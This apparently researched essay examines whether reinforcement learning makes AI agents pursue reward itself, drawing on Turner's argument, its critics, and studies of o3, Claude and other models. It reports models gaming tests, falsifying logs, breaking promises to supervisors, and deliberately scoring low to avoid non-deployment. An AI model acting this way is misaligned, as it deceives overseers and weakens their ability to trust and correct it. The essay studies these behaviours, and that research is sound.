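Suppose a robot has just put trash in a bin. Its network had given the action "drop" a probability of 0.2, and the action had an advantage of 1. If three features feed into that action and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight from each feature to that action grows by 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) × the feature's activation.

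| Feature | Activation | Growth of its link to "drop" |
|---|---|---|
| There is a bin ahead | 2 | 0.16 |
| The wall is blue | 1 | 0.08 |
| Reward is likely | 0 | 0 |

If the third feature's activation had also been 1, its link would have grown by 0.08, just like the link for the blue wall. The update works the same way for features about reward as for any other feature.

Turner uses a blue room to answer people who expect an agent to learn early on to do whatever leads to reward. He asks why the robot would not learn to do whatever leads to a blue wall. This is a fair reply about the first few updates, but over many rooms the robot will sometimes drop trash in the wrong place beside a blue wall, and those updates will weaken what it learned about blue walls. An accurate forecast of reward, by contrast, would remain a good guide in every room and on every task.

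Turner concedes part of this. He writes that if an agent trains on tasks as different as mazes and sonnets, all of them may strengthen computations about reward, while each strengthens its own skills only in a narrow context. He adds that such training favours agents motivated by the rewarded activities just as much as agents motivated by reward.

### The robot and the button

In Turner's main thought experiment, a person trains a robot to collect trash by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot eventually learns what the button does and considers pressing it itself, which would give it reward even if it collected no trash.

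Turner sees no reason why the robot would press the button. Its past rewards strengthened the computations for recognizing trash and putting it away, and it has never been rewarded for trying to get rewards. An intelligent robot would also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and put away less trash, so a robot that cares about trash has a reason not to press it. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals a robot might have.

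This assumes that training gave the robot a goal about trash, and CoinRun makes that less certain. The robot might instead have learned to please the person, or to get the person to press the button, and either goal would fit its training just as well. The closer the learned goal is to getting the button pressed, the less reason the robot has to stay away from the button.

The prediction also depends on how people run the training, including the order of events. If the robot bumps into the button early in training, the update will make it more likely to do so again. Turner therefore suggests keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee the consequences of pressing it.

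A robot with no interest in reward could still seize the button. Quintin Pope, in a remark Turner includes in the essay, says that an AI would probably want to control the button to prevent unwanted changes to its values. An observer might easily mistake this for a desire for reward.

### Theorems that require trying everything

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will eventually find the best policy for a given reward. If they applied to the robot, it would end up pressing the button whenever that gave more reward than collecting trash.

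Value iteration is one method with such a guarantee. It keeps a table with the value of every situation and repeatedly updates each value from those of the situations that can follow. Suppose collecting trash gives 1 point per step indefinitely, which is worth 10 points with a discount of 0.9. Pressing the button gives 100 points once, on the tenth step from here, so it is worth 100 × 0.9⁹ = 38.7 points. Each round of updates carries the button's value back one step, so after ten rounds the table shows a higher value for walking to the button than for collecting trash.

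A policy gradient method, by contrast, learns only from what the robot does. If reaching the button takes ten unusual moves, each with a probability of 0.1, the robot will get there by chance about once in ten billion attempts. Until it does, the 100 points have no effect on its weights. Guarantees for trial-and-error learning typically require the learner to keep trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that a real robot that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself. Similarly, a drug on the other side of the world might be extremely rewarding, but the way people learn doesn't force them to go and take it.

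Thorough exploration wouldn't have helped the CoinRun agent either, because no action in its training levels could have shown whether the reward came from reaching the coin or the right-hand end.

Without the theorems, reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but it may still be likely. An agent that understands where its rewards come from can work out what the button would do without pressing it first. A language model may have read about reward buttons before it receives its first reward. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet tried to analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

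### Does selection for reward favour wanting it?

People also argue that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that by the same reasoning, evolution should have produced animals that aim at genetic fitness, because it selected for genetic fitness, and it didn't.

His more concrete reply is that selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets a reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selection for reward then favors reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally strongly, so an agent that aims at reward has no advantage over one that aims at red objects.

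This refutes the inference, but it doesn't make reward optimizers unlikely, because the goal of getting reward also fits the training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which uses CoinRun as its example of goal misgeneralization, says that reward tampering can also be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. On that view, the reward signal is another wrong goal that an agent may learn because it matched the right one during training.

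A critic of Turner's essay argues that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. This is most plausible when the scoring has mistakes. Suppose an agent trains on 100 programming problems, and the tests for five of them reject correct solutions but accept certain wrong ones. An agent that solves every problem correctly scores 95, while one that writes whatever the tests will accept scores 100. Training therefore favours the second agent if it ever produces those wrong solutions.

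The second agent still isn't necessarily a reward optimizer, because passing the tests and getting reward still happen together. That would change if the agent got reward without passing the tests, perhaps by editing the file that holds its score, but training can reinforce this only if the agent tries it. Scoring mistakes can therefore bring the learned goal closer to reward without making reward itself the goal.

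### Does a good predictor want low loss?

Turner says a similar lesson applies to loss signals, since a loss also provides updates that reshape the network. A language model's low next-token loss doesn't imply that the model wants the loss to be low.

One can adapt Turner's test to prediction by asking whether a system would choose easily predicted text over accurate predictions. It has no such choice during pretraining, because the text is fixed, but when it writes, each token it produces becomes the next token of the text. A system whose goal was to predict its own text correctly could give "stove" a probability of 1 after "She put the kettle on the" and write it every time. A model that has only learned the frequencies in the earlier example will keep to them, with an average loss of 0.80 nats. This isn't conclusive, because a model that had low loss as its goal but couldn't tell its own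 writing from training text would do the same.

A system may also pursue a low loss without valuing it. In one reply to Turner, aliens train a captive human to predict their texts and operate on the human's brain after every mistake. The captive has no interest in the score, but might copy answers to avoid surgery if the aliens left an answer key in view. A network can't copy this way during pretraining if the answer is never in its input.

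### Agents that plan

The writer Gwern objects that some agents do optimize reward, because they plan. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations, and its reward depends only on who wins. Gwern notes that when such programs are ahead, they will sacrifice pieces or territory if this makes victory more certain, since a bigger margin adds no reward.

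Turner agrees that an agent optimizes reward if most of its power comes from searching over an explicit reward. He doesn't think this describes AlphaZero, whose search relies on a network's estimates of how good positions are. The network learned from past rewards and may have come to favour something that merely correlated with winning. Gwern treats the estimates as a shortcut whose errors disappear if the program searches far enough.

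Gwern is right about unlimited search, but real programs have to stop searching at some point. According to *Reward Function Design*, complex plans in actor-critic systems generally rely on the learned value function instead of the true reward, and the two differ in unfamiliar situations. A planner that used the CoinRun critic would have planned a route to the wall, while one that could check each route against the game's actual rule, 10 points for touching the coin, would have gone to the coin.

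Even the second planner might not press a reward button. Its rule is about coins, and it would press the button only if its model of the world included the button and counted the points from it. As with Ringer's "e" maximizer, pursuing what the reward rule describes is different from pursuing the number itself. Gwern's chess example establishes only the first kind of pursuit, whereas Turner's definition concerns pursuit of the number.

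Gwern also argues that a model-free outer algorithm can produce an inner algorithm that optimizes reward, which would undermine Turner's prediction even for PPO and REINFORCE. A simple network with no inputs that has learned to choose the left arm of a bandit will keep choosing left after the arms swap, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right. But the recurrent networks that Wang and colleagues trained could adapt with their weights frozen.

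So training a network with PPO or REINFORCE doesn't prevent reward from guiding the trained network's decisions. But collecting reward is the only task in a bandit, so a bandit experiment can't show whether the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

### Reward as the researchers' target

Another reply to Turner is that reward is certainly the target of the people who design the algorithms. They keep the methods that raise reward on their benchmarks and discard those that don't, so the field searches for methods that build better reward maximizers. On this view, Dreamer, a method in which an agent learns a model of its world, would produce an agent that is better at seeking cheese in a maze than the method Langosco and colleagues used.

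This adds a second round of selection, with the same weakness as the first. If the benchmark always puts the coin on the right, researchers will keep a method that produces agents that run right. But they also want methods that work across many games and in new situations, and testing broadly removes many accidental correlations, so this selection is likely to produce agents that reach the coin more reliably. It wouldn't show whether those agents care about the coin or the points, because the benchmark awards points for the coin in every game.

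### Reward as evidence

*Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk by de Font-Reaulx (2026) on natural agents such as people and animals, proposes a different relationship between reward and goals. We seem to expect reward to be both a simple signal that updates what an agent has learned and the thing the agent is ultimately trying to get. If it is both, then science and love are only ways of triggering the signal, and the ideal life consists of pressing a button that triggers it.

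De Font-Reaulx argues that the mind aims at a hidden quantity, "basic value", and that reward signals are evidence about it, just as light reaching the eye is evidence of an object's distance. Other evidence can also change the mind's estimate of basic value. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though they have received no new reward. A person could discount an artificially produced reward after learning its cause, as they can with an optical illusion.

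TD learning still works on this view if the signal is right on average. Suppose a food has a basic value of 0.3 and eating it produces signals of 0.1 and 0.5 equally often. If nothing else of value follows, the average TD error is zero when the estimate is 0.3, so the estimate settles around 0.3. A systematic error doesn't average out. If the agent's real target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the estimate for a donut will settle at a value that reflects its sweetness.

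De Font-Reaulx and Turner agree that the reward signal need not be what an agent pursues. Turner thinks training can build many different goals into an agent, whereas de Font-Reaulx says that every motivation aims at the same thing and only the estimates change. De Font-Reaulx's view is hard to apply to the CoinRun agent because the training program has no variable for basic value, and the update is the same whether we call the 10 points evidence of that value or the goal itself.

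The two descriptions predict different behaviour from an agent that finds out its reward signal is faulty. An agent that treats reward as evidence should then discount the signal, and de Font-Reaulx concludes that such an agent, if rational, wouldn't press a reward button. But the agent has to be able to represent where the signal comes from, and neither TD learning nor PPO requires a network to learn this.

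### How reward can become the target

Turner's negative point still holds despite these objections. A number doesn't become the goal of the network it trains just because it is called "reward" or because training increased it. People who say that an agent seeks reward have to show either how it came to do so or that it behaves that way.

Turner's prediction is much less secure. Reward could become a target for an agent that receives information about its rewards, trains on many tasks that have little in common besides reward, or can exploit mistakes in the scoring. A designer can also build a planner that searches directly for actions with high reward. Turner's case is strongest for an agent like the one in CoinRun, which had one task, no memory and no access to its score.

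People are also an awkward example for Turner. He thinks that most people, if they had to choose between pleasure without pizza and pizza without pleasure, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. That is close to the choice in his definition. He doesn't equate pleasure with reward in the brain, and he expects reward to be a secondary motive in generally intelligent agents. Still, the example makes whether an agent seeks reward a question of how strongly it values reward compared with other things.

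Measuring that in CoinRun would require a coin that gives no reward and a switch elsewhere that gives 10 points. The agent would also have to know which one gives the reward, and the original agent had no way to find out. A language model can read a description of what will earn a reward, so researchers can change the description and see whether the model's choices change to match.

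## Whether language models have come to seek reward

The CoinRun agent began training with no concept of reward, whereas a language model's pretraining text usually covers rewards, graders and reinforcement learning. The model can therefore reason about what will score well from the start of reinforcement learning, and further training can strengthen this habit.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Two of them begin with the question of what the tests will check, and both pass. Of the other six, two pass. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so GRPO gives each passing attempt an advantage of 1 and each failing one −1. The attempts that began with the question have an average advantage of 1, and the others have an average of −0.33, so the update makes the question more likely. If the question had made no difference to the pass rate, both averages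 would have been zero.

Turner initially doubted that AI systems would come to seek reward. He reasoned that reward-seeking would probably have to appear early in training to become a system's main goal, and that a system wouldn't have a concept of reward so early. He has since withdrawn that argument because language models learn the concept before reinforcement learning begins.

### What Turner now expects

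Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. First, pretraining text contains the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and a model that classifies itself as a smart AI may behave that way. Second, models have turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, so a developer could probably get one to prioritize reward by instructing or training it to. Third, as in the example above, the model already has a concept of reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

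Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimizer. Models often cheat on coding tasks, which many people take as proof that he was wrong. He replies that "reward hacking" refers to two different things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the answers that the tests expect directly into the code. In reward optimization, a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function to always return the highest possible number. He thinks almost all the cases researchers have observed are specification gaming, while his prediction was about reward optimization.

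A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether the model values reward in itself. If a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", Turner sees four possible readings. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its pretraining text. It may want reward as a means to some other goal, or it may value reward in itself, which is the only reading that would contradict him.

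To meet the criteria he has set out, a published result would have to show a model that, given a clear choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward, chooses the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. The model must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns them. Under a stricter prediction, stereotypes about AI must also not be the cause, which researchers could check by repeating the result with a model trained without text about AI.

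The requirement about influencing the signal makes this test harder to meet than Turner's 2022 definition, which concerned only the choice. A model that always wrote what it thought its grader wanted, whatever the user asked for, could meet Turner's definition but fail this test.

Turner's main evidence is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), which tested whether models that had learned milder kinds of gaming would go on to tamper with their own reward. Turner cites only 8 cases in 33,000 trials. This result matches his prediction, but the models are now old, and it provides little evidence about models that pursue high scores without touching the code that computes them.

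### More talk about graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed o3, a reasoning model, through part of its reinforcement learning. This stage came before any safety training and aimed only to improve the model's capabilities. They looked for "metagaming", reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario.

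Such reasoning became more common in tests of the model's conduct and in hard engineering tasks. In the conduct tests, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training had included no tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in a task where the model could falsify a log to avoid penalties, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

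In some transcripts, the model appears to admit that it seeks reward. In one, it weighs which answers to give a safety board to "maximize final reward", and adds that it cares only about its grade for the conversation. But the model also used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, which fits Turner's reading of such talk as loose language. In the same test, the model talked more about reward and oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model's reason for a misaligned action can't be read directly from what it wrote.

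Between the end of capabilities training and o3's release, metagaming in the log task fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Seeing less metagaming isn't necessarily reassuring, because the model may have learned to report honestly for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a similar tendency in that model to reason about how its outputs will be graded, with only modest effects on behaviour. A monitor of the model's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

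Evidence from a later model, Claude Fable 5, suggests that awareness of graders affects its behaviour. Its activations differ between environments that are easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the activations away from the representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So the model uses some information about graders to score well, though it need not value the score itself.

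### Changing what a model believes the grader wants

The obvious experiment is to tell a model what its grader rewards and see whether the model does it. In one such test, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt shows a grader that rewards even numbers. A late checkpoint of o3 (a copy saved near the end of capabilities training) answered 4. This is very nearly Turner's choice between reward and the task. In a set of tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions directed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts.

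Models can recognize such tests. One model made a choice that looked loyal to the user, but its stated reason for following the user's preference was that the graders would reward it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by changing the model's beliefs before the test. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. The documents described what a grader rewards but never how a model behaves, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

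Teaching a model only that the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) would not show whether it seeks reward, because it may start writing them on the assumption that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, serving users can't explain the difference, because it would have the opposite effect.

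They tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, it identified the right party for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original version of that model already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but a small lean towards the grader is then not reliable evidence that a model seeks to please it.

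Comparing checkpoints over time avoids much of this problem, because any bias in the documents would affect every checkpoint. Across four checkpoints of o3, the model on average gave increasing weight to the grader's preferences relative to everyone else's. The balance changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, so the model wasn't just becoming more deferential to whatever the documents described.

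Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task.

| What the model had learned | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

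The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of breaking the promise (the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it) by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint showed a similarly large gap on the log-falsification task.

The 87 percent should be interpreted cautiously because the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour, while those describing one that rewards honesty changed it greatly. The model may already have expected graders to reward finished tasks, as they usually do in coding. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader would run unit tests, and broke its promise.

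Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with rewards on coding problems until they learned to edit the test files. In the comprehension test, the average shift towards the grader's taste rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so gpt-oss, at least, seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

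### Has anyone settled Turner's prediction?

One result in the table above seems to pass Turner's 70 percent mark. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise 91 percent of the time even though it needed the forbidden tool to complete the task, so it appears to have chosen reward over the task.

That reading is too generous, because the early checkpoint also kept its promise 76 percent of the time under the same belief, even though it was much less sensitive to the grader. Documents that discuss honesty at length seem to have made both checkpoints more honest, and a model may also keep a promise because it made one. The difference in promise-keeping between the two beliefs shows the grader's influence, and that difference can't be compared with Turner's 70 percent.

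The odd-number test and others like it come closer to his choice, and the rate on those was about 40 percent. These results also don't show o3 trying to change the reward signal, as Turner requires. Neither does a case from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model's cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model on that setup. Learning what the tests contain is a way to pass them, so Turner would probably call this specification gaming.

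His prediction therefore still holds as he worded it, but it leaves out much of what people wanted to know. In 2022 the question was whether a trained agent would care about its reward or only about the things that had earned it. The late o3 checkpoint broke or kept a promise depending on what it believed would be rewarded, which is hard to explain if it had learned only to write good code.

The evidence from Højmark and colleagues doesn't show that o3 valued reward as an end, because they define reward-seeking to include a model that pleases the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Their evidence that reward-seeking grew also comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and from checkpoints that had no safety training. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so if a new model showed no gap, researchers couldn't be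 sure whether it was indifferent to the grader or hadn't learned what the documents said.

### Reward-seeking from documents alone

A model can also start to reason about maximizing reward without ever having received any. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the training of pretrained models at Anthropic on two sets of fictional documents. One set describes Claude as driven to maximize reward and often cheating to get it, while the other describes Claude as following the user's intent and never cheating. Neither set contains an example of cheating.

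The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cut corners, and a scratchpad described in the instructions as hidden from oversight. The table shows the percentage of responses in which a classifier found each behaviour.

| Model and documents | Reasoning about maximizing reward | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model, no documents | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Largest model, Claude cheats | 7.3 | 9.1 |
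| Largest model, Claude never cheats | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Haiku, no documents | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Haiku, Claude cheats | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Haiku, Claude never cheats | 0.3 | 2.9 |

Only the next-token loss had changed these models' weights, so their reasoning about reward came from text. Finding such reasoning in a model therefore does not by itself show that training with reward produced it. This also supports Turner's worry about stereotypes, since the documents present one in concentrated form.

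In the third row, some of the documents about an honest Claude described following the user's intent as the best way to maximize reward. After training on them, the largest model reasoned about reward more often, yet it cheated less. Whether reasoning about reward led to good or bad behaviour depended on which behaviour the model treated as earning reward.

These changes don't show that the models wanted anything. A pretrained model continues text, so after training on text that says Claude is obsessed with reward, it may simply write what such a Claude would write. The changes were also small and took a lot of text to produce, about 150 million tokens for the cheating version. More realistic later training removed most of the effect. In several versions, reward-seeking reasoning stayed less than 1 percentage point above its usual level.

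A tendency to seek reward may persist, though, even when a model's behavior hardly shows it. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained models on examples of helpful answers, after which the models showed very little reward-seeking. The researchers then rewarded them in a simple environment that encouraged cheating. All the models cheated more, but those that had earlier been trained on documents about a cheating Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the rest, which suggests that the rewards revived a tendency the documents had created.

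Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without such documents. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that it amplified a model's tendency to behave differently under oversight, though the model had seen no demonstrations of this. No prompt or document had told the model that it was in training or how to behave when someone was watching.

### Fitness-seekers

Turner expects training to produce many different drives and thinks reward is unlikely to become the main one. Researchers at Redwood Research reach a rather different view by considering which motives training favours. In their behavioral selection model, a motive gains influence over a language model's behaviour when it produces actions that lead training to strengthen that motive. To predict which motives will gain influence, they consider what each would make the language model do and whether that would help the motive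 survive training.

A motive aimed at something closely tied to good scores does well almost everywhere. Several motives could produce the perfect record of the earlier agent that writes whatever the tests will accept. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sorts them into three families:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that being selected would help them achieve later, such as long-term power, so they score well as a means to it.
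- Patchworks combine many narrower motives and habits that together happen to score well.

A patchwork of habits, each suited to a kind of task, is close to what Turner has in mind. The argument against it is that a patchwork has no habit for a new kind of task. If the model can still work out what would score well, each new task slightly strengthens a general motive to score well. Schemers also have a general motive, but they need an extra step of reasoning ("score well now, because it will help later"). Training never requires that step, because simply wanting to score well is enough, so the step might disappear.

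These arguments concern the pressure that training puts on models, and Redwood Research calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Training doesn't push behaviour all the way to maximum reward. Many models probably finish training without exploiting tests they could have exploited, because they never happened to try. If the training tasks are similar enough, a patchwork of narrower motivations can also do well on all of them.

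In this account, reward is only one of the things a fitness-seeker might want. One kind wants a high reward for the current episode. If it found a bug that let it overwrite the reward used for its own weight update, it would do so even if its code failed every test. If it did this reliably, it would meet Turner's condition about influencing the signal. Another kind wants to be the model that the company ends up using, and would give up reward for that.

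One conduct test offers slight evidence that o3 is motivated at least partly by the consequences for its deployment or abilities. In this test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will stop its developers from deploying it. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, the released version of o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8 percent of samples, up from 1.7 percent at the end of its capabilities training. A model that cared only about its test score would have no reason to get questions wrong on purpose. But o3 may have guessed that some other grader was watching, and it took no misaligned actions in about nine out of ten samples.

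### An offer of real reward

Redwood Research proposes an experiment called an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model understands that the developers may decide not to deploy it if it does.

| What the model mainly wants | Response to an honest test that it believes |
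|---|---|
| To do the task as intended | Declines |
| Reward in the current episode | Takes the reward |
| To be deployed | Declines, to avoid being replaced |
| Long-term power | Probably declines, for the same reason |

If a model trained in the ordinary way kept taking the reward across many kinds of task, Turner would be wrong. Refusals would be much less informative, because both the model he expects and a model that wanted to be deployed would refuse. A reward-seeker might also refuse if it thought the developers were lying and would interrupt it. Training models not to take the reward could make refusals even harder to interpret, since a model can learn to distrust the offer instead of losing interest in reward.

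Documents like those in the promise experiment could help separate the refusals. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the grader rewards short answers while an automatic rule deploys models that give long ones, and teach another copy the reverse. A reward-seeker should give answers of the length the grader rewards, while a model that wants to be deployed should give answers of the length the rule selects. The documents would also have to make clear that users and developers don't care about length, or a model that only wanted to be helpful might follow the rule as a clue to what people prefer.

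The two views also differ on what more training should do. If training mostly builds habits tied to particular tasks, a model's sensitivity to its grader should stay strongest on tasks like the ones that earned it reward. If training favours a general motive, that sensitivity should spread to unfamiliar tasks as the range of rewarded tasks grows. The late o3 checkpoint's behaviour in the promise and log tests fits a general motive better, since its training had not included alignment tests. But both tests closely resembled the agentic work it had trained on, with tools to use and a job to finish. A stronger test would change the model's beliefs about the grader and look for an effect in a setting unlike a coding task, such as ordinary conversation.
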